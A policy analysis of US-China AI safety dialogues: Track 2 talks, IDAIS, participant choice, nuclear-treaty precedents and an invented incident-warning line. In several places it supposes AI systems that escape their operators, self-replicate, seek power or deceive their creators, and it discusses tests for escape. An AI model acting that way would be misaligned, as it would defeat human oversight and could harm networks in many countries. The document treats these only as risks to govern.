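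| Intelligence staff | No | What a rival can do; how to detect cheating | Yes, for monitoring | Yes, by casting doubt on compliance | Realistic verification | The meeting becomes a chance to spy |
| AI safety institutes | No | How to test models | Often, for testing | Seldom | Technical advice from inside government | Little power over companies |
| Scientists | No | Risks and research methods | Sometimes | Seldom | Independent evidence | Leaks; others mistake them for official voices |
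| Companies | Only for their own conduct | Their own models | Yes | Yes | Limits that work in practice | Rules that suit the companies |
| Civil society | No | Harm to the public; gaps in official accounts | Seldom | Sometimes, through public opinion | Outside scrutiny and legitimacy | Early publicity; doubt about whom they represent |

Whom to bring in depends on the subject of the talks. Military officers are indispensable in talks on drones that stray across a border but could be marginal in talks on biological misuse. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. A narrow scope also makes it easier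 to choose the participants.

Intelligence staff are usually more useful outside the room. They can brief delegates beforehand and judge whether their own side would detect a violation, without giving the other side a reason to treat the meeting as an espionage operation.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Participants in Track 2 talks cannot commit a government. In October 2019, Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began one of the longest-running Track 2 dialogues on AI. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

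CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese side, including two retired senior colonels, a professor of military law and a specialist in human-computer interaction, and says that a few important members prefer to stay anonymous. None of the listed employers is an AI developer. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, was leading the American team in January 2025, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

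The talks are deniable because the participants do not speak for their governments. Suppose an American expert suggests that both countries give advance notice of large exercises with autonomous drones. The Chinese experts respond, and both teams tell their contacts at home, who can adopt the idea, change it or ignore it. If a newspaper finds out, both governments can truthfully say that they proposed nothing. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the outcome. He adds that serving officials seldom have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of a single question.

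Because the talks are deniable, neither team knows how much support a suggestion has in the other government. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than Americans do. Tsinghua CISS, for example, says it does commissioned research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries. An American could therefore mistake a Chinese scholar's own opinion for a message from Beijing.

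The organisers published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on subjects that included how AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos on failures were among the most useful. They showed each team that the other understood the dangers. A government that believes its rival is ignoring those dangers has a reason to take fewer precautions itself.

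The teams later played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell whether the United States or China had caused an accident. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Both sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each could learn what the other feared most from the scenarios it chose.

The dialogue's main published product is a set of parallel glossaries. CISS reports that its experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that the two teams reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. The published definitions are still separate, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) states that none of the American definitions is official. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the teams exchanged 20 more terms about AI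 risks in February 2025 and that each defined nine of them.

Separate definitions are still useful to negotiators. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. If Chinese officials used the same term for a blackout in one large city, the two governments could promise to report catastrophic risks but report very different events.

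### How much influence the dialogue has had

Participants cite the promise that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons as evidence of their influence. Brookings had reported seven months earlier that the two teams of experts agreed on this principle, but that sequence does not prove that they influenced the promise. The first version of the American declaration on military AI had included a similar commitment in February 2023, so the idea was already circulating in at least one government. The experts may have helped Chinese officials decide that it was safe to accept. Better evidence would be an official's account of how they made that decision, or a draft that passed from the experts to the negotiators.

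DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a series of talks that shows more clearly how ideas can reach officials. The American participants met Pentagon officials before a round in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant claimed that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the 2023 Biden-Xi summit without Track 2 talks. But the participant spoke anonymously and had an obvious interest in crediting the talks.

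The official Geneva meeting in May 2024 was also poorly prepared, despite years of expert dialogue. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue, called it "shambolic". Expert dialogue may have even less influence on Congress. According to China Focus, the researchers who join Track 2 talks and the people who brief congressional committees work in largely separate professional circles.

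### Dialogues among scientists and business people

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. They have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since 2023. Participants in Beijing proposed red lines against AI systems that can autonomously copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out a later proposal that would require developers to show authorities in their own country that their systems will not cross such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, also calls for emergency preparedness and independent research on verification.

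IDAIS scientists sign public statements, while the Brookings and Tsinghua teams keep most of their discussions private. A government finds it harder to dismiss a warning as foreign propaganda when famous scientists from rival countries have signed it. But a scientist who has publicly endorsed a red line is less free to explore a compromise on it, and none of the signatories can order a company to comply.

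Business people have a larger role in the digital economy dialogue that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, had 16 Chinese and eight American delegates, according to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The delegates included people from an insurance company, an investment firm and the Chinese semiconductor industry's association.

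The delegates recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also proposed that leading AI laboratories and safety experts hold a separate dialogue on loss of control. They wanted AI companies in future talks, so that governments would not negotiate without knowing what the industry needs. None of the delegates is listed as affiliated with a leading AI developer.

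The same document asks governments to allow more chip exports for civilian purposes and suggests trials of Chinese robots in American factories. These may be sensible ideas, and including them gives business people a reason to attend. But officials reading the recommendations have to work out which would reduce a security risk and which would mainly help companies sell more products.

### Like-minded participants, signals and spying

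Sceptics say, with some truth, that such talks attract people who already agree. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose participants who want to solve the problem and will follow the rules of the meeting. This improves the discussion but excludes many of the people a government would later have to persuade. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that foreign-policy and military professionals dominated Track 2 talks on AI. Some participants also attend several dialogues. Xiao Qian, for example, was a delegate to the digital economy talks and is a leading member of the Tsinghua team.

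A government learns little when such people agree and more when they disagree, because they have strong reasons to agree. In early 2025, for example, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant in the Brookings dialogue, doubted that the methods then in use would lead to AI that matched people across most mental tasks. Schneider replied that what leaders believe matters more than who is right, since a leader who thinks a machine has reached that level may let it make military decisions.

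Organisers can partly correct for like-minded participants by inviting some people who distrust the other country but are willing to listen. Guest and colleagues recommend a mix of hawkish and dovish views, partly to protect the dialogue's reputation. Each team could also present the strongest objection to a proposal that it expects from its own defence ministry or legislature. If the other team cannot answer the objection, the proposal is probably not ready for officials.

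Governments can also use Track 2 talks for signalling. A government can appear cooperative by letting experts attend, without giving anything up, and friendly scholars can float an official position as their own. This can be useful, but a one-sided exchange is a bad sign. Schneider noted in 2025 that the United States had already published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable public statements from China.

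Participants expect spying. A former American official told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting was probably there to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because intelligence reports could get the American message to Beijing faster. That reasoning works only if participants say nothing they want to keep from the other government.

### What experts can discuss safely

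In *Topics for track IIs* (2024), Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, examine two ways experts from rival countries can leak sensitive information when they talk. Participants can spread knowledge that helps others build more dangerous AI, which Guest and Williams call proliferation. They can also reveal how advanced their own country's AI is when their government wants to keep that secret.

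Safety research can spread dangerous capabilities because many safety methods also make AI more useful. For example, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to follow instructions more reliably. This makes the model less likely to cause an accident, but also more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

Participants can reveal capabilities without describing them. If an employee says their company has started testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, others may infer that its newest model can. They may draw similar conclusions if one team keeps bringing up AI-assisted cyberattacks. A neutral chair could reduce this risk by choosing cases from published research, so that the choice of subject reveals nothing about either side.

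| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety practices | Lessons from published audits and risk assessments | Details of how a developer audits an unreleased model |
| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Dangerous abilities that officials have seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | Possible institutions and red lines | Private test results that support a proposed red line |
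| Keeping AI from third parties | When researchers should delay publication | How a company protects its models from theft |
| Technical safety | Detecting unusual behaviour; preventing failures when AI systems interact | Better ways to train models on human feedback |
| Tests of models | Whether a model could escape human control | Whether a model could help with a weapon or cyberattack |

The last row is the most relevant to the testing methods that Washington and Beijing planned to exchange in 2026. Testers often try to bring out a dangerous ability through careful instructions or extra training. A rival that learns how they did this for biological weapons also learns part of how to misuse the model. A model's ability to escape its own operators is harder to imagine as a weapon against another country, so Guest and Williams favour sharing tests for that ability. But they warn that these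 tests could also help developers build AI agents that work independently. Their warning matters more now that companies are competing to sell such agents.

It is also uncertain whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which developers take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. In a later model, this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Guest and colleagues also point out that expert meetings probably spread little extra information, since researchers who want to share an insight can publish it or present it at a conference.

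### Advice on running the talks

Guest and colleagues based their advice on handbooks on unofficial diplomacy, their own experience and earlier scientific meetings, especially the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Historians credit Pugwash with helping to limit nuclear tests and missile defences. But its reputation in the United States suffered because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics considered sympathetic to communism. Organisers of AI talks should therefore look for funders that neither country associates with a political cause.

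They also recommend the Chatham House rule against naming speakers. Organisers might publish only some names, since publicity can protect a well-known scientist's credibility but damage a junior researcher's career. A short public summary can show each country that experts in the other share its concerns. When a discussion stalls, a few people with a common profession may make more progress by talking separately. Indian and Pakistani submariners, for example, may understand one another better than the full delegations do.

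Participants from other countries can make the talks look less like a contest between the United States and China. But most countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so inviting those experts could leave the Chinese participants feeling outnumbered. Organisers can add people from neutral countries, but some may know less about the subject.

Guest and colleagues suggest that scientists discussing accidents with very advanced AI spend little time on military uses of AI, because the subject encourages participants to think about winning. This advice does not suit the dialogue between the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, who meet specifically to discuss national security. They dealt with the same problem by writing scenarios in which neither side wanted the accident.

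### Companies

Three of the four selection questions favour involving AI companies. The companies know the most about their own models, would have to apply most limits on them, and could undermine a deal by complying slowly or lobbying against it. They can also make promises about their own conduct, as Zhipu did at the Seoul summit.

But companies cannot make commitments on a country's behalf, and voters did not choose their executives. Companies also stand to gain or lose a lot of money from the talks. A large developer might support expensive tests that its smaller competitors cannot afford, or tell negotiators that a limit is technically impossible when it is only costly. Officials who know less than the company may find it hard to tell the difference.

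In arms control, industry has both helped and hindered agreement. Chemical manufacturers helped governments test inspection methods for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and the main American industry association urged the Senate to ratify it. Drug companies feared that proposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would expose trade secrets, and the United States rejected that proposal in 2001, partly because of the risk to commercial information. Both industries had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the chemical manufacturers had helped to work out inspections they could accept.

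At Évian, AI executives could make their case to the G7 leaders over lunch but had no part in the decisions. That division of roles is reasonable, but the public cannot easily judge how much influence the executives had. Publishing written submissions after the meeting would let other companies and independent experts challenge the executives' claims.

Edelman contrasts multistakeholder forums, where companies and civic groups take part alongside governments, with intergovernmental ones, which generally do not invite them. Edelman thinks outside participation matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because no state has a monopoly on AI.

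Companies excluded from a forum can still lobby their own governments, where other delegations have no chance to answer them. But open participation favours large companies, which can afford to send more people to more meetings than civic groups can.

Governments can use companies' knowledge without letting companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Negotiators could ask several competing companies the same technical question separately, then ask an AI safety institute to check the answers. They should also require every adviser to declare financial interests. If all the developers say that a test would take six months, but the institute runs a similar one in three weeks, negotiators can ask the developers to explain the difference.

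### Civil society

Civil society includes campaign groups, professional associations, trade unions and religious organisations. Its representatives can raise harms that officials and companies would rather not discuss, and tell the public when a government breaks a commitment. They can rarely commit anyone else to an agreement, and it is often unclear how many people they speak for.

The best-known statistical evidence for including civil society groups comes from peace agreements. *Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) examined how long peace lasted after 83 agreements that warring parties signed between 1989 and 2004. After allowing for other differences between the conflicts, it found that the risk of peace failing was 64% lower when agreements included civil society groups.

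That is a large effect. If an agreement without civil society had a 20% chance of failing each year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years. An agreement with civil society, and so a 64% lower risk of failure at any given time, would have about a two-in-three chance.

But the study was observational, and governments and rebels who let civic groups take part may already have been more serious about peace. Statistical controls can only partly correct for that. The result was also clearest in non-democratic countries, where civic groups may have given an agreement legitimacy that the government lacked.

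The finding applies only weakly to AI security talks. After a civil war, churches and women's organisations live among the people who might start fighting again, and can persuade them not to or warn others. No comparable community decides whether a secret data centre obeys a limit on training. Civic groups in China also have little freedom to criticise their government, so they could not check its conduct the way American groups can check Washington's. And a violation of an AI agreement could stay hidden for years, whereas renewed fighting after a peace agreement is visible.

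Civic groups are likely to be more useful in open talks on autonomous weapons than in confidential exchanges about model tests. They can document attacks, interview survivors and challenge official claims about human control. On limits for advanced models, they can compare companies' promises with the models they release and help employees who report violations. They need published commitments to do this, but not access to secret test results.

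## Changing the participants as talks advance

Organisers have to choose the participants again whenever the work changes. Civic groups can do little to help two governments define an AI incident, but they may be very useful a year later, when a legislature is deciding whether to approve the result. A seismologist or a model tester may be indispensable in the first month and have nothing to contribute when lawyers are negotiating a withdrawal clause.

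### Six stages

Most talks go through six stages: exploring, setting the agenda, bargaining, winning approval at home, operating the agreement, and widening it. These stages overlap, and talks often have to return to an earlier one.

Exploratory talks should establish whether an agreement is possible and what it would have to cover. Scientists and retired officials can do most of this work if each team includes someone who can report to its government. Ministers should not take part, because others will treat a minister's guess as a national position. The experts have finished when both teams can write down the same description of the danger and a list of the questions that only governments can answer.

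Setting the agenda takes fewer people with more authority. In October 2026 Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed the need for "the buy-in from Beijing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Each government should send someone who speaks for the leader, and should consult any ministry that could later claim authority over the subject. Companies and other states can join later. Bargaining can begin once both leaders have approved the same mandate in both languages. The US-China channel has its leaders' approval but no published rules on staffing or on which incidents require a warning, so it is probably still between agenda-setting and bargaining.

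Bargaining needs the smallest group that can trade concessions and write a text. A political lead, a diplomat, a lawyer and one or two specialists from each side may be enough, as long as the people who will carry out the deal can read the drafts. States that may join later don't need to take part yet. Negotiators can check whether the text is complete by asking one official from each government who did not help write it to apply it to a dozen cases. This is a better check than whether either side wants further changes, because both may accept a text that they read differently.

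Winning approval at home involves the most people, including legislators, military chiefs, companies and campaigners. The other government's negotiators should stay out of the domestic debate, since a rival's praise rarely helps a treaty win approval. This work has to start during the negotiations, while objections are still easy to address. The agreement is ready to begin when the people who will run it have money, legal powers and instructions, which may be some time after leaders have signed it.

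Duty officers, inspectors and engineers then carry out the agreement. The envoys can leave, returning for reviews and for disputes that the specialists cannot settle. New members should wait until the arrangement has worked under some strain.

When the founders expand the talks, candidate states should help write the terms of entry. States that would contribute nothing beyond their signature can join last. The founders should pause expansion if the work of including new members outweighs the safety they add.

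### The test ban of 1963

The first official talks on banning nuclear tests, in 1955, brought together the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The talks failed because of disagreements over verification. In 1958 the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to let experts meet first.

The Conference of Experts spent that summer in Geneva comparing ways to detect explosions. It concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the other nuclear powers did the same. Three-power talks opened on 31 October.

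The experts had left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. Both questions were political, and the governments argued about inspections for the next four years.

The technical findings also came into dispute. In January 1959 American officials announced that, according to new data, underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the matter, saying that a political conference should not take up technical subjects. The American analysis was wrong, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Soviets had challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a re-evaluation found the mistake. The experts had probably gone home too early, since a standing joint group with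 access to the data might have found the error much sooner.

By the spring of 1960 the governments had narrowed the dispute to the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests. They left both points for a summit in Paris, which collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. The Kennedy administration resumed the talks in 1961, but they stalled over inspections again. In January 1962 the Soviet Union walked out after 353 meetings, according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand from 20 inspections a year to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five, but Khrushchev would not accept more than three.

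A secret exchange between the leaders restarted the talks in June 1963. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. Two weeks later small American and British delegations arrived in Moscow. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts that the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew and nobody answered. Geophysicists were the specialists in underground tests, so the Americans took their absence as a sign that a full ban was impossible. The delegations agreed on a text in ten days.

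The negotiators could work quickly in 1963 because Khrushchev had already conceded the main point. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962 without success. The Cuban missile crisis probably had more to do with his concession than the size of the delegations or the choice of delegates.

Kennedy still had to win over the Senate, where opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have defeated the treaty. The Chiefs supported it after Kennedy promised extensive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Underground tests continued for three decades, so the promises that won the military's approval took away much of the treaty's value as a limit on weapons development. Public pressure for a full ban weakened once the fallout had gone.

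The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and more than 100 states eventually signed it. Most gave up nothing, since they had no nuclear weapons to test. France and China stayed out, and France later held 50 atmospheric tests and China 23. China thought the talks were directed against it, with some justification, because Kennedy had told the American envoy to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear programme.

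The test-ban talks support meeting with experts early and keeping them available afterwards, but they are a poor guide to bargaining over limits on AI. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from their own territory, but not a training run. In 1963 the negotiators avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, out of the ban. Two governments could similarly begin with AI incidents and leave training limits for later, but this would postpone the harder problem.

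### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Negotiations on the NPT also began with the superpowers. In the summer of 1966, the American official Adrian Fisher was instructed to show a draft to the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, "on a personal basis" and to say that neither man's opinion would commit his government. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999) gives a Soviet negotiator's account of what followed. In September the two foreign ministers set up a working group with three main members on each side. The group usually met in an American official's hotel room in New York, and by Christmas it had almost finished the first two articles, which forbid states with nuclear weapons to transfer them and other states to acquire them.

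American allies influenced these talks without attending them. In September the negotiators agreed on wording to recommend, but President Lyndon Johnson rejected it at Camp David in early October because he feared it would damage NATO and especially relations with West Germany. Congress also had some influence before there was a treaty to vote on. According to a U.S. Department of State account, congressional views helped shape the American position on inspections. In both cases, the work of winning approval began during the negotiations.

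The wider negotiation took place in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned members. It worked by consensus, with the United States and the Soviet Union as permanent co-chairs. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical draft treaties, with the article on inspections still blank. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, Johnson (1967) promised that the committee could negotiate over the draft and said that the treaty must respond to the needs of all nations, with or without nuclear weapons.

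India's delegate, V.C. Trivedi, replied five weeks later that the superpowers and their allies had been negotiating among themselves for about a year, while the non-aligned members had only just seen a full text. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) also records his main objection to the text's content, which was that states without nuclear weapons would accept a firm prohibition and the nuclear powers would offer in return what he called a "platitude" about disarmament.

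The co-chairs presented a revised draft in January 1968. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968) shows that the British minister Fred Mulley went through the changes article by article and said that most had come from the committee's own proposals.

| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | Draft of January 1968 |
|---|---|---|
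| Transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Unchanged |
| Inspection | Blank | Compulsory for states without nuclear weapons |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to develop it | Also a duty to help others develop it |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Preamble only | A commitment to share any benefits |
| Nuclear disarmament | Preamble only | A duty to negotiate |
| Nuclear-free zones | Preamble only | An article recognising them, as Mexico had proposed |
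| Amendments | Could bind a party that objected | Bind only the parties that accept them |
| Duration | Unlimited | A conference decides after 25 years |

The committee won concessions on almost everything except the central bargain. Mulley was glad that nobody had altered the first two articles, which were much of what India objected to. He thought the co-chairs had finally found simple wording and that it would be a mistake to complicate it.

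According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the committee could not endorse the treaty without unanimity, so the co-chairs looked for a procedural way to send it to the UN General Assembly. After a few more changes, the Assembly approved it in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The whole negotiation took 21 months.

States with a seat on the committee did not reliably join the treaty. Of the eight non-aligned members, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and Ethiopia had ratified it by the time it took effect in March 1970. Egypt joined in 1981, Burma in 1992 and Brazil in 1998, and India has never joined. The eight received a nearly complete text, so their record is not a fair test of full inclusion. But India objected to the bargain itself, so an earlier invitation would probably not have changed its position unless the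 superpowers had offered to limit their own arsenals.

The complaint about disarmament has lasted because the duty to negotiate had no deadline. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) lists disarmament among the disputes that remained unresolved after the NPT review conference of May 2026. That conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The immediate cause each time was a dispute about something other than the unequal bargain: a weapons-free zone in the Middle East in 2015, a Ukrainian nuclear plant in 2022, and mainly a sentence about Iran in 2026.

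The NPT differs from most proposed AI agreements because it let its two main drafters keep their arsenals. Limits on AI training would fall first on the United States and China, which would make it harder for them to agree but give other states less reason to call the result discriminatory. The NPT could also separate states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, while no test that clear exists for AI developers. China Daily reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, goes further and says arms control is not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, partly because governments lack the data such negotiations need.

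### Whether two governments should go first

The NPT is fairly good evidence that two rivals can settle difficult wording faster than eighteen states can. An agreement may also be stronger while it has few members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* found that the postwar trade agreement GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, had the greatest effect on trade when they had the fewest members. As more states joined, the effect shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The later members may have differed from the founders, so the growth in membership isn't necessarily the cause.

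Talks don't always need to start small. Gilligan points out that when the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited. An agreement between the United States and China on training would cover a higher share of the relevant computing power with only two members. Share of computing power is a poor measure of coverage for AI incidents, since an AI agent that escapes its operators could enter networks in almost any country.

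If other states join the talks from the start, they do not have to choose between signing a finished text and rejecting it. They may also comply more willingly with rules they helped to write, and notice problems that the founders missed. But including them makes talks slower and harder to keep secret. During the NPT talks, Romania told Western delegations what the Soviet bloc was discussing in private, and Moscow responded by sharing less with Romania.

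A reasonable compromise is for the two founders to settle the terms that bind only themselves, and to show other states an outline of everything else before writing the full text. This would delay the founders by a few months, but a government such as India's could raise its main objection while they could still address it. If the founders intended to ignore the objection, consultation would only make the resentment worse.

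Chinese scholars have proposed both widening US-China agreements and avoiding an exclusive group. In May 2026, the newsletter aisafetychina summarised their articles in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* and noted that the articles do not represent official policy. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bringing it into the UN. Sun also wanted the United States and China to add practical rules for assessing and controlling risks, arguing that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

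Of Britain, France and Russia, Russia would be the most important to add, because the other two made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. Bringing in every nuclear-armed state would be harder, partly because Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. In a wider forum, the 2026 NPT conference, states failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

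Sun's two aims could also conflict. Each practical rule that Washington and Beijing add makes the text more useful to them but gives Russia or India another reason to refuse it. The two governments could avoid this by inviting others to endorse the one-sentence principle now and keeping the detailed procedures between themselves until they have tried them.

Aisafetychina reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against letting a "closed club" of leading AI states govern the technology, and wanted developing countries to take part. Cai also wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules defined by the United States, which resembles India's complaint about the superpowers in 1967. But the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, argued that only China and the United States can lead other countries towards an effective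 framework. The think tank may be right, but the two countries could start the process without writing every rule.

### An example: a warning line that grows from two states to all

Suppose that two rivals, A and B, want to warn each other when an AI system escapes its operators and might enter the other's networks. The states, dates and numbers in this example are invented, and the actual US-China channel may develop quite differently.

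| Stage | Participants | Decision rule | Publicity | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring, months 1–6 | Six experts from each side, including people who have handled cyber incidents | None; the experts record disagreements | Subject public, speakers' names private | The teams agree on whether to warn in at least 8 of 10 past incidents |
| Agenda, months 7–9 | An envoy for each leader, with technical advisers | Both agree | Subject and dates public | Both leaders approve one mandate in two languages |
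| Bargaining, months 10–15 | Diplomats, lawyers, incident specialists and a military officer from each side; companies answer written questions | Both agree on every clause | Offers private; an outline goes to other states | Two officials who did not write the text apply it alike to 12 new cases |
| Approval, months 16–20 | Ministries, legislatures, armed forces, companies, civic groups | Each state's own law | Full text public | Duty officers have staff, money and legal powers; companies must report incidents to their government |
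| Operating, months 21–32 | Duty officers; envoys at reviews twice a year | Either side may send a warning; both must agree to change the rules | Yearly number of warnings, without technical details | Each side answers 20 out of 20 surprise test messages within an hour |
| Widening to five, months 33–44 | C, an ally of A; D, a partner of B; E, which is aligned with neither | All five agree | Terms of entry public | The new members pass the same tests, and all five complete a joint exercise |
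| Widening to twenty, months 45–62 | Fifteen more states with large data centres or exposed networks; a small shared office | Two-thirds majority on technical rules | Draft changes open to comment | The office handles two simultaneous incidents in an exercise |
| Open to all, from month 63 | Any state that names a duty officer and passes the tests | Two-thirds majority on technical rules | Text, members and reviews public | None; members review the line every two years |

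The experts start with incidents that newspapers have already covered, so neither team has to reveal a secret. Chan recommended a similar start for the real talks and called it "selective sharing". In the example, the teams at first agree on only six of the ten cases. Most of the other four involve AI systems that broke into a network but did no damage. The experts settle two of the four and leave two for the envoys, with a note on why they disagree.

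A wants a first warning within an hour, and B wants to allow a day. They settle on four hours for a short message with no technical details and three days for a fuller account. The text also requires companies to tell their own government within two hours of an escape.

The test in the operating stage is deliberately hard. A duty office that answers 90% of messages in time has only a 12% chance of answering all 20 test messages in time, while one that answers 99% has an 82% chance. A state that fails can fix the problem and try again.

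C, D and E have seen an outline since the bargaining stage and have watched the exercises. E asks the founders to warn any affected state, whether or not it has joined. A and B accept this because it requires little of them and makes it harder to call the line a closed club. They also keep their original line, so a dispute among the five cannot cut them off from each other.

The line has to work differently as more states join. Five states can connect every pair with 10 direct lines, but twenty would need 190, so they set up a shared office with one link to each member. Each member also receives more warnings. If every member sends four urgent warnings a year to all the others, each receives four with two members, 16 with five and 76 with twenty. With all 193 UN members, each would receive 768, about two a day, and duty officers would soon stop treating them as urgent. Before opening the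 line to everyone, the members therefore decide to send urgent warnings only to states that an incident may affect, and to put the rest in a weekly bulletin.

### When a company objects and the government changes

Suppose a leading developer in A objects at the start of month 19, with two months of the approval stage left. The company says it cannot report an escape within two hours because its engineers need about eight to tell one from an ordinary network fault. The negotiators had sent the company written questions during the bargaining, but its lawyers answered them without asking the engineers.

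A's government should first find out whether the objection is true by separately asking three competitors the same question and having its AI safety institute time an exercise. If companies could meet the deadline by spending more, A could pay for more staff or insist on compliance without renegotiating with B. In this case, the exercise takes seven hours, so the clause won't work as written and the two states must repeat the bargaining stage for that clause alone. They agree that companies will report a suspected escape within two hours and confirm or withdraw the report within twelve. B has to consent because it will receive more false alarms.

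Renegotiating the clause takes three months. If nothing else happens, A and B finish the last two months of approval, and the line opens in month 24, three months late.

But an election brings a new government to power in A at the start of month 21, while the clause is still open. On the original schedule, the line would have opened that month, and the new leader would only have had to decide whether to keep it. Instead, A's negotiators have a mandate that the new leader never approved, so the talks must return to the agenda stage. The review takes three months. The negotiators need one more month to finish the clause, and the new ministers take the full five months to approve the text. The line opens in month 30, nine months late. The company's objection alone would have delayed the line by three months, but it also left the text unfinished when the government changed.

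The experts' findings still hold after the election because they concern the incidents, not A's politics. The two sides can also keep the clauses they have settled, unless the new government wants different terms. It may well want a few changes to show that the agreement is its own, so B would be wise to keep a harmless concession to offer.

| What has changed | Stage to repeat | What can remain |
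|---|---|---|
| New evidence contradicts the experts' findings | Exploring, for that question only | The mandate, if the danger is still the same |
| A new leader takes office before the text is complete | Agenda | The experts' findings and, if the leader accepts them, the settled clauses |
| A company shows that it cannot carry out a clause | Bargaining, for that clause; then any approvals it affects | The other clauses |
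| A new leader takes office after the line has opened | Approval, while the line keeps running | The text and the duty officers |
| A member stops answering test messages | Operating tests for that member | The line between the other members |
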